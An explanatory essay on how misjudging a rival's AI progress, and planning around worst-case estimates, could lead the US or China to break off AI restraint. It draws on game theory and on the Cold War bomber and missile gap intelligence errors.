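# Misperception of Rival AI Progress and Worst-Case Estimates as Causes of Defection from AI Restraint

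## What restraint, defection and misperception mean in an AI rivalry

Restraint in artificial intelligence means holding back development that an actor could pursue, whether under an agreement or unilaterally. A company shows restraint when it delays training a stronger model until its safety work catches up, and a government does when it tells its companies to wait. Defection means abandoning or secretly breaking restraint that others are observing. Two rivals that both prefer a slower pace may still race, because each must act on its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs may be wrong.

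The rivals here are the United States and China, and the few companies in each that build the most capable ("frontier") systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Alibaba in China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) considers the problem from both sides. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States may give up a strategic lead. If the Chinese government restrains its developers but believes that American laboratories are secretly pressing on, it has strong reason to defect, even if no American laboratory has cheated.

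At the start of December 2026 the United States and China had no binding agreement to slow AI development. After a summit in Washington in September, they did announce an AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed there that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers the use of AI in war, not the pace of development. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories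 needed to keep their lead.

Some companies have gone further than the governments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to do it. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering, Trump showed no interest, and part of the American industry stayed out. Leicht warned that if a single major developer defected, almost as much risk would remain as before. Singer thinks methods for checking whether a company keeps a promise to slow down are still at an early stage.

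Countries fear falling behind in AI mainly because a rival could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe what superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks) would have to do to confer such an advantage. It would have to increase military power suddenly, since other states could keep up with gradual gains or intervene before the leader pulled away. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would not be defenseless. Katzke and Futerman assume these conditions for the sake of argument and do not defend them.

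How exposed a government feels depends partly on judgement. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives an example from the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to withstand even a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

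### Three beliefs that can be wrong

Misperception is a false belief about a rival. Governments can overestimate a rival, as American officials did in the late 1950s when they feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, but they have also missed real threats. In an AI rivalry, the false belief may concern how capable the rival is now, how fast it is progressing, or what it wants.

It is easy to confuse a rival's present capability with its speed of progress. Analysts usually state the capability gap, the distance between two actors' best AI systems, in months. A follower six months behind will catch up in a year and a half if it gains one month every quarter, but never if it gains nothing. An analyst who has the gap right and the speed wrong will misjudge how long the leader can safely hold back. The area in which the follower is behind also matters. Bessent judged China "probably many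 years behind" in building its own chips, and in the same interview warned of "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. Both statements can be true, but an official who applies the first to Chinese AI as a whole will be too relaxed, and one who applies the second that broadly may be too alarmed.

What the rival wants is harder to establish, and the evidence on China is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, which American opponents of a pause can cite. One company's plan doesn't establish what its government wants, though a cautious American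 official will hesitate to ignore it. The "fearmongering" remark is also hard to interpret. Singer took it partly as resistance to American containment of China's economy, and thought the position might well change as Chinese companies see more signs of danger in their own models.

A state that knew a rival's present aims perfectly would still worry that those aims might change. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state satisfied with the status quo may become dissatisfied later.

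A worst-case estimate is a judgement of the most a rival could have or do, rather than what it probably has or will do. Unlike a misperception, it need not contain a mistake. An official may correctly believe that the rival is probably a year behind and still plan for the small chance that it has drawn level. A mistake arises if a colleague reads the plan and concludes that the rival has probably drawn level.

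### Two games that can end in a race

What each side stands to gain determines whether beliefs about a rival's choice matter. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, offers two simple models, the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to actor A and the second is the payoff to actor B, with higher numbers being better. The numbers for the assurance game come from Katzke and Futerman, who call it a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the reward for racing alone, which is 12 instead of 2.

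The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing pays better in both cases, so better intelligence about B's plans would not change A's choice. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. This holds if they play the game once. Jervis noted that if they play it indefinitely, the prospect of future rounds can make cooperation rational, and expectations about the other side matter again.

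In the assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Jervis used Rousseau's version, the stag hunt, in which all the hunters eat well if they stay at their posts, but one who chases a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. In an example with two rivals, A and B, A gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if only B holds back, 1 if both race and 0 if only A holds back. A does best by matching B, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that chance at 50%, holding back is worth 5 on average and racing 1.5. If A puts it at 5%, holding back is worth 0.5 and racing 1.05, so A races, even though the payoffs are the same and B may have intended to hold back all along. The trust threshold, the probability of the rival's restraint above which holding back is the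 better choice, is one in nine with these numbers. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because racing is better even when A is certain that B will hold back.

Suspicion also creates more suspicion. A hunter may worry that a companion misunderstands the situation, lacks self-control or distrusts someone else in the party. Jervis pointed out that once the worried hunter says so, the others have more reason to expect him to leave his post, and so more reason to leave theirs.

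Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game because the winner would not escape its dangers. A race could provoke a war, the winner could lose control of its own system, and even a controlled system could concentrate enough power to end democracy at home. But they give an example of how a state might still race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to wait. The example is crude, since it assumes that building first entirely removes the danger from China, but it shows that a decision to race can depend on a single estimate of what another government will do.

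Roussel and colleagues are less sure which game the two countries are in. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think the harm from losing control is small enough relative to the prize, a race is the only stable outcome, especially when they are nearly level. If they think the harm is very large, both pause. The assurance game lies between these extremes, as does a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a pause looks limited at present, though they expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads.

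Their model makes the contrast between the two games less clear. They stress that states act on their perceptions of these quantities, so a mistaken belief can also change which game a government thinks it is playing. An official who wrongly believes that the rival has almost caught up may conclude that a race is the only stable outcome, and from then on give little weight to any assurance about the rival's plans.

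### The security dilemma

No world government exists to protect states from one another, so each looks after itself, and much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and seize any rival's colonies, whatever the British intended. Officials who overlook the dilemma make matters worse. They know their own intentions are defensive, assume the rival knows it too, and so take the rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that any nation complaining that the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis's spiral model describes how states that want only security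 can drive one another into an arms competition in this way.

Awareness of the security dilemma carries its own risk, because it can lead leaders to mistake an aggressor for a state with limited aims. British leaders in the 1930s believed that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Jervis thought their policy would have suited a Germany with such limited aims, but Germany wanted more, and the policy helped to destroy Europe.

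### From evidence to the rival's reaction

A belief leads to a broken restraint through evidence, an estimate, a decision rule, an action and the rival's reaction, in that order. American chip policy in November 2026 illustrates each step, although Bessent did not present his estimate as the reason for the new controls.

Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that American licences allow them to buy. Bessent estimated from this that China was trying to build its own chips and remained years from success. Another analyst could have taken the same low orders as a sign that Chinese chips were already good enough.

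A decision rule turns an estimate into a choice. Three officials with the same estimate may recommend different things because one acts on the most likely case, another acts on the worst, and a third waits for clearer evidence. The rule also covers which options officials consider. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

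On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Officials in Beijing will use the restrictions to judge American aims. If they already suspect that the United States wants to contain China, they are unlikely to judge those aims generously, and officials in Washington will then use China's response to judge Chinese aims.

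The steps should be kept separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better intelligence corrects a bad estimate, but it may not change the plans of an official who prepares for the worst case, because knowing more about what is probable doesn't rule the worst case out. The rival's reaction can also hide the original mistake. Suppose that A is holding back and B wrongly believes that A is racing. B races, and A sees this and races too. Anyone who examines them a year later will find A racing and may conclude that B was right from the start.

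## How American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles went wrong

Twice in the 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in the means to deliver nuclear weapons. They feared a "bomber gap" from 1955 until about 1958 and a "missile gap" from 1957 until 1961, but neither existed. The US government has since declassified many of the estimates behind the two scares and the CIA's own inquiries into them. The most important are National Intelligence Estimates, the formal agreed judgements of the American intelligence agencies, in which individual agencies can record dissents.

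### The bomber gap

The Bison was a Soviet jet bomber that looked comparable to the American B-52. Western observers saw one at the May Day parade of 1954 and up to ten flying together in the spring of 1955, during rehearsals for the next parade. According to a briefing paper from that spring, described in *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (David, 2018), the US Air Force had expected the Soviet Union to have 50 Bisons in service by mid-1957, but now expected Soviet factories to build 55 by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957. By 22 May, the magazine *Aviation Week* was accusing senior officials of hiding the new aircraft from the public, according to *New Russian Planes*, a press report in the Papers Past archive.

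The best-known incident came two months later, at the Aviation Day display in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they saw at least 20 Bisons pass the reviewing stand in several formations. An air force can rarely put all its aircraft up at once, so analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might own 40. There were probably only ten, possibly every Bison then in existence, flying past more than once. In the Arms Control Wonk (2012) account, the planes were instead ten Bison and Bear bombers (the Bear was a propeller-driven type) that passed six times. In a chapter on the missile gap that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that nobody has ever confirmed the theory of repeated passes.

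To forecast the size of the future fleet, the Air Force also needed a production rate. Kaplan explains that its analysts estimated the floor space of the Fili aircraft plant in Moscow, the number of shifts and how quickly workers would improve, and concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. This fit their belief that Soviet leaders wanted to threaten a wide range of American targets as soon as possible. American analysts had also engaged in mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one's own side did. They expected Soviet bombers to develop in the same order as American ones, from a copy of the B-29 through an equivalent of the B-36 to something like the B-52. When the Bison appeared ahead of this schedule, they took it for the start of a crash programme.

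In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears. In the foreword they explained that their figures for 1959 were for forces the Soviet Union "could acquire" and probably would, but that they could not "say with confidence" that it would have them. They added that Soviet leaders might turn to missiles instead, as they later did. But in the conclusions, a page later, the agencies wrote that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union "will have some 400 BISON and 300 BEAR aircraft". The estimate's title referred to "gross capabilities", which the agencies defined as the probable maximum scale of attack. It was a worst-case estimate, but an official who went straight to the conclusions would have taken it for a forecast.

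Two kinds of evidence undermined the forecast. In June and July 1956 the U-2, a new American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, photographed nine Soviet bomber bases without finding a single Bison. According to the Cold War Museum, this showed that the existing fleet was smaller than analysts had thought, but not that production had stopped. Meanwhile, Edward Proctor's economic analysts at the CIA studied tail numbers in photographs that American air attachés had taken near the Fili plant. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The plant was building in batches of five, at about half the assumed rate. The CIA memo *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) recorded ten Bisons and nine Bears over Red Square.

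By 1958 the agencies' projections of Soviet bombers were close to the actual numbers. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range bomber force. Kaplan thinks the CIA and the Air Force were still deadlocked when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The agencies could then abandon their forecasts of a large bomber force without changing their view of Soviet aims, by supposing that Moscow had decided to pose the same threat with missiles.

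### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States and that nobody could shoot down. In December the American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten missiles ready for use some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought it could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

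Later writers disagree about these figures. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA predicted 100 missiles for 1960 and the Air Force predicted 500. Kaplan attributes the 500 to a November 1957 estimate, which predicted that number by the end of 1962, or 1961 if the Soviet Union hurried. But the December estimate contains both figures, and Air Force intelligence concurred in it without dissenting on either. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing from the same week, estimates that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

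Kaplan also believes that Air Force analysts carried the number 500 over from their bomber forecast. The December estimate described the number as arbitrary. To test whether the Soviet economy could support a large missile force, it assumed one of 500, worked out the trains, launch pads and crews that force would need, and found the cost bearable. It acknowledged that there was no evidence of a Soviet plan for such a force, and no direct evidence of mass production or launch sites, but still included the 500 figure in its conclusions.

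The shock of the Soviet tests also led the agencies to abandon a nearly correct forecast. They had expected the first Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, but in December they moved the date about two years earlier. The first one went on combat duty in January 1960.

The table compares five successive estimates with the number of launchers the CIA later concluded had existed. Most of the figures come from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history. The last estimate is the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

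| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force for mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | no dissent | none given | none given |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
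| **Actual launchers** | **4** | | **91** | |

The December 1957 and August 1960 figures are for missiles, and the others are for launchers, which matter more because a missile cannot be fired without one. The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies' September 1961 range for mid-1963 included the true number, but the Air Force figure was still almost three times too high.

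Much of the error came from wrongly assuming that the Soviet Union would widely deploy its first ICBM, known in the West as the SS-6. The missile was powerful and reliable, but it was very large, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in it for long. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The analysts did not know of this decision at the time, and they took the continued SS-6 tests as a sign that wide deployment would follow.

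### From possible to probable

In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union "could have" a three-to-one lead in missiles in the near future. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap. He explained that earlier figures had described a "theoretical Soviet capability", whereas the new ones described what Soviet leaders would probably do.

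Officials and their critics had been comparing the most the Soviet Union could build with what the United States actually planned to build, which made a projected Soviet lead almost inevitable. Gates's figures allowed a fairer comparison, but senators noticed that the estimated threat had shrunk just as the method changed. At a hearing on 29 January, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the administration had changed the "yardstick". Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied that the lower numbers also reflected better evidence. There was some support for his answer. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to conduct 20 to 30 more ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August it had conducted only 15, and the panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort.

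The February 1960 estimate used the new method of giving a probable figure, but its 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 were still far too many. Soviet intentions were at least as hard to observe as Soviet missiles. The agencies thought Moscow wanted a force large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if it expected one, whereas the Air Force thought it wanted decisive military superiority and so predicted more missiles. (A similar dispute arose in 1976, when an outside panel known as Team B accused the CIA of underrating Soviet aims.) In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, proposed that the agencies publish both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had, which would have made readers less likely to confuse the two.

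### Looking for launch sites

In early 1960 the analysts could not find the missiles. In February, Roland Inlow, head of the CIA's missile branch, reported that nobody had identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. In April an interagency group finished checking about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, classed four others as possible and none as probable, and judged most of the rest doubtful or clearly wrong.

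Air Force intelligence concluded that the people searching for Soviet missile deployments were missing the evidence. The CIA's estimators were also reluctant to conclude much from the lack of evidence. According to a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, filed with the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), they followed the rule that a lack of firm evidence of deployment could not be taken to mean that the missiles had not been deployed.

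The rule made sense for individual launch sites. The U-2 photographed only about 15% of the Soviet Union in all its flights, so it could easily have missed a few sites. But a force of 500 missiles would have left other traces. Inlow estimated that building it on the projected schedule would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, and many factories. Such an effort is much harder to hide than a launch pad, so the failure to find any sign of it should have carried more weight. Inlow and Proctor saw this problem, and Parkinson and Potter report that it baffled them. In August 1960 the Director still chose a projection of 400 missiles by mid-1963.

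A failed search is informative only if it had a good chance of succeeding. In September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where launch sites were most likely, so they were willing to say that the Soviet Union had only a few missile complexes in operation or under construction.

In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, explained why his staff gave numbers. They would have preferred not to, because the evidence on production and deployment was fragmentary, and for a less important weapon they could have waited. But the ICBM was the one threat the United States had no answer to, so they felt obliged to give a figure.

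### Bluff, dissent and politics

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In a paper that June, the CIA accepted the claim about mass production as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

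The bluff also worked indirectly. In September 1961, Air Force intelligence still cited Moscow's "aggressive foreign policy" as one reason to believe it had a substantial missile force. But a government bluffing about its strength will also behave aggressively, so the same behaviour could equally well have pointed to a small force.

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth. In August 1960 they predicted 200 missiles by mid-1963, half the Director's figure, and in June 1961 they thought the Soviet Union had only "a few" launchers. According to Kaplan, few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took their low numbers seriously. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain if the Soviet threat looked small. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. But the Air Force had just as strong an interest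 in making the threat look large. Analysts had reason to check the figures of any service that stood to gain from them, but they could not tell from those interests alone which figures were right.

One attempt to defend the high estimates ended up weakening them. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the manufacturer of the American Atlas missile, persuaded Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. The CIA had counted six ICBM firings. An interagency committee found no others and suspected that Lanphier's sources had included shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected, correctly, that a country could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960 after only six tests, since in his company's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests to become reliable. Over the following months Dulles and his staff came to accept that the estimate of Soviet missiles,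 rather than the count of tests, must be wrong.

By then the fear was well established in public debate. In November 1957 a panel appointed by President Eisenhower had completed the Gaither Report, a secret study of how the country could survive a nuclear attack. Newspapers soon published its warnings, and one reported that "enormous" arms spending was vital to survival. Democrats preparing for the 1960 election used both the report and Sputnik to their advantage. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association faults him for preferring the Air Force's numbers to those of Eisenhower's officials, but acknowledges that the official estimates were also too high.

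### How photographs settled the question

Eisenhower was reluctant to use U-2 flights, though they were a good source of evidence, because they violated Soviet airspace, Moscow protested, and his administration hoped to negotiate on arms control. At the height of the controversy he stopped the flights for 16 months. He later allowed them again, and on 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was due to fly over suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where there were launch facilities to photograph.

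In August 1960 Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, returned its first film. That mission produced more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 successful U-2 flights together, though in less detail. Over the next year Corona missions showed that many suspected sites held no missiles or were at an early stage of construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Analysts also learned that the Soviet Union was testing two new ICBMs, which made it less likely that the country had ever intended to deploy the SS-6 in large numbers. The agencies combined this evidence in their September 1961 estimate.

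The same photographs showed that the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet medium-range missile force. They had correctly estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, but many more were planned or under construction than they had expected. They wrote that Soviet planners apparently wanted a larger medium-range force than the agencies had thought. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later found that American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were not always too high after 1961 either.

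### How far the errors drove the buildup

Stoertz judged that the estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis but had not caused it. He gave more weight to the Soviet tests and Sputnik, and to the public's habit of comparing estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. He wrote his review in case the CIA's Director wanted to use it to brief a new administration, so he had some reason to be gentle with the agency. But part of the American response was plainly a reaction to real events. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 prompted Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

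Better evidence from U-2 photographs helped the administration resist Air Force requests for more B-52s. The photographs helped Eisenhower much less in public, because the flights were secret, even from Congress.

The correction of 1961 had less effect on missiles. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs by 1967, although its intelligence agencies had disproved the missile gap before the first one entered service. Bird and Bird argue that the new estimates at least gave the government a sounder basis for its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. But the agencies also gave the government a reason to keep building. In September 1961 they still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963.

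No agreement limited either side's bombers or missiles in these years, so neither government had a limit to violate. The closest thing to restraint was Eisenhower's refusal to buy more bombers. If a treaty had limited missiles, the Air Force's suspected launch sites would have been suspected violations, and American officials would have had to decide whether to keep observing the limit while they searched. If the treaty had also allowed inspections, officials might have learned whether the suspicions were correct before Corona showed them.

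## How often governments overestimate and underestimate their rivals

By the early 1970s many American writers on arms control argued that the United States kept overestimating Soviet forces and building more weapons than it needed, which drove the Soviet Union to build more as well. They cited the bomber and missile gaps as examples. Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) tested the claim of overestimation by comparing American forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed.

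### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

Wohlstetter found 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the annual Posture Statements, in which the US Secretary of Defense presents programmes and budgets to Congress. He checked these predictions, made between 1962 and 1971, against Soviet deployments up to mid-1972, the latest date he could verify. He excluded short-term forecasts that mostly covered launchers already under construction, because they left little room for judgement.

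Each prediction was a range. The low figure never exceeded the number the Soviet Union deployed, the middle of the range exceeded it twice, and the high figure nine times. The table gives the average ratio of predicted to actual numbers, so a ratio below 1 means the forecasts were too low.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | High figure too high | Low ratio | Middle ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
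| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

These ratios make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the predicted missiles already existed or were visibly under construction. When Wohlstetter counted only the missiles that the Soviet Union later started and completed, the middle predictions for ICBMs averaged a third of the actual increase, and the high predictions averaged half.

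He chose the Posture Statements over intelligence estimates partly because the Secretary gave precise numbers and used them to justify American weapons programmes. The Secretary had also said that his high figures were above the highest in the National Intelligence Estimates, so if his were too low, those in the Estimates should have been too. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, that they were too low. The 1963 estimate, for example, projected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs for 1969, but the actual number was 858.

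Because Wohlstetter started in 1962, he left out the missile gap, which he accepted was an overestimate. He thought embarrassment over that error had encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme. Analysts also misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1964 and 1965 the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, roughly the number that some American strategists thought sufficient to deter an attack by threatening cities. Many people, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, concluded that the Soviets did not intend to catch up. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) had already reported no sign that they were trying to match American numbers. When construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or because a new missile was nearly ready, officials and outside advisers took this as a sign that the buildup was ending.

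The 51 predictions are weaker evidence than 51 independent predictions would be, because they came from two Defense Secretaries and concerned one country over one decade. A single wrong assumption about Soviet aims could have produced dozens of the low forecasts. The predictions refute the idea that the United States always overestimated its rival, but they do not show that the next estimate is likely to be too low, and Wohlstetter did not claim that they did. He thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly.

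### Whether an overestimate leads to more weapons

Wohlstetter also disputed the second part of the argument, that a government that overestimates a threat will build more weapons. A government has other uses for its money, and if the threat looks large enough, it may decide that responding would be futile. McNamara opposed a large missile defence for American cities mainly because the Soviet offensive force was already substantial and could grow further. On that reasoning, an inflated estimate of Soviet missiles would have made the defence look even less worthwhile.

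Underestimating a rival can increase military spending. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), Wohlstetter gave the example of the United States, which spent heavily on air defences in the 1950s. The studies behind the programme assumed that the defences would not face ICBMs before the late 1960s. With a more accurate forecast, the programme might have looked pointless from the start.

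He added that a government may build more because it expects its rival not to respond, which would make a lead easier to gain. He thought this might partly explain why the Soviet Union went on to deploy more missiles than the United States. This possibility complicates attempts to protect restraint by convincing a rival that one will hold back. In an assurance game, that belief encourages the rival to hold back too, but a rival that wants an easy lead may see an opportunity to take one.

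American spending on strategic forces fell by almost two-thirds from the late 1950s, while Soviet spending rose fairly steadily, so Wohlstetter thought "race" was the wrong word. His examples show that an overestimate does not always cause a buildup, but there are too few of them to tell how often it does.

### What the missile counts left out

The journal *Foreign Policy* printed three replies alongside Wohlstetter's second article. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone accused him of attacking a straw man. They argued that nobody serious believed American overestimates were "invariable", and that the one sentence he quoted as evidence had no citation and was about who set the pace of the arms race.

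They also objected that the number of missiles was only part of the threat. American officials had overestimated how soon Soviet missiles would be accurate and carry several warheads each, how widely the Soviet Union would deploy missile defences, and how soon China would have ICBMs. The officials had used these forecasts to justify American missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles. Halperin and Stone pointed out that officials could also make a small threat look large by releasing secret information selectively, regardless of the full estimates.

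Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, recalled a forecast that the Soviet Union would have some 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The United States had put multiple warheads on its missiles partly to get through the defences it expected.

But Nitze did not think the forecast had been unreasonable. The Soviet Union had tested one system against both aircraft and missiles, and dropped the missile role after deciding that the system could not cope with the new American warheads. If he was right, the American response helped make the forecast wrong. Anyone who compares old forecasts with what happened will count this one as an overestimate, although it might have come true if the United States had done nothing.

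The third reply came from the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had invented the phrase "missile gap". He thought Wohlstetter had understated the evidence that American intelligence had been too optimistic.

A CIA review of February 1976, included in a volume of documents with comments by Garthoff, gives some support to both sides. It found that the estimates from 1966 to 1975 at first understated the number of Soviet ICBMs, as Wohlstetter had argued, and overstated missile defences, as his critics had argued. Analysts assessing the threat to American missile silos expected accurate Soviet warheads too soon, but underestimated how many there would be and how much weight the missiles could carry.

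Paul C. Warnke, another former defence official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 without disputing his figures. As his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), he thought nuclear superiority had no practical use, so it hardly mattered who was ahead. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new weapons programmes and show further restraint if Moscow responded in kind. On this view, an error of a few hundred missiles in either direction was no reason to abandon restraint.

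The dispute continued after both men had died. In *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (Arms Control Today, 2019), Gregory Jones, who had supplied many of Wohlstetter's figures, defended Wohlstetter's articles as an attempt to base policy on facts. The younger Warnke replied that Wohlstetter had picked the measures that suited him and ignored the large American lead in missile warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) presented a study that builds on Wohlstetter's work to challenge the claim that American weapons programmes set off arms races.

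### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb led many of the scientists who worked on the American one to support a crash programme. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) call this a mistaken sprint, a rush to develop a weapon in the false belief that a rival is racing too. They count the American rush to build ICBMs during the missile gap as another.

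Germany had a nuclear programme, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a major effort to build a bomb. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the programme's physicists thought it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The American project continued, and in 1944 it used 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had pressed for it, later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives.

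Belfield and Ruhl nevertheless think the scientists were "surely right" to support the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. The scientists were wrong about Germany but not careless, and they could not safely allow it to be the only country with the bomb. Belfield and Ruhl blame the lack of intelligence more than the decision, and argue that better information could have reduced the need for the project and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons.

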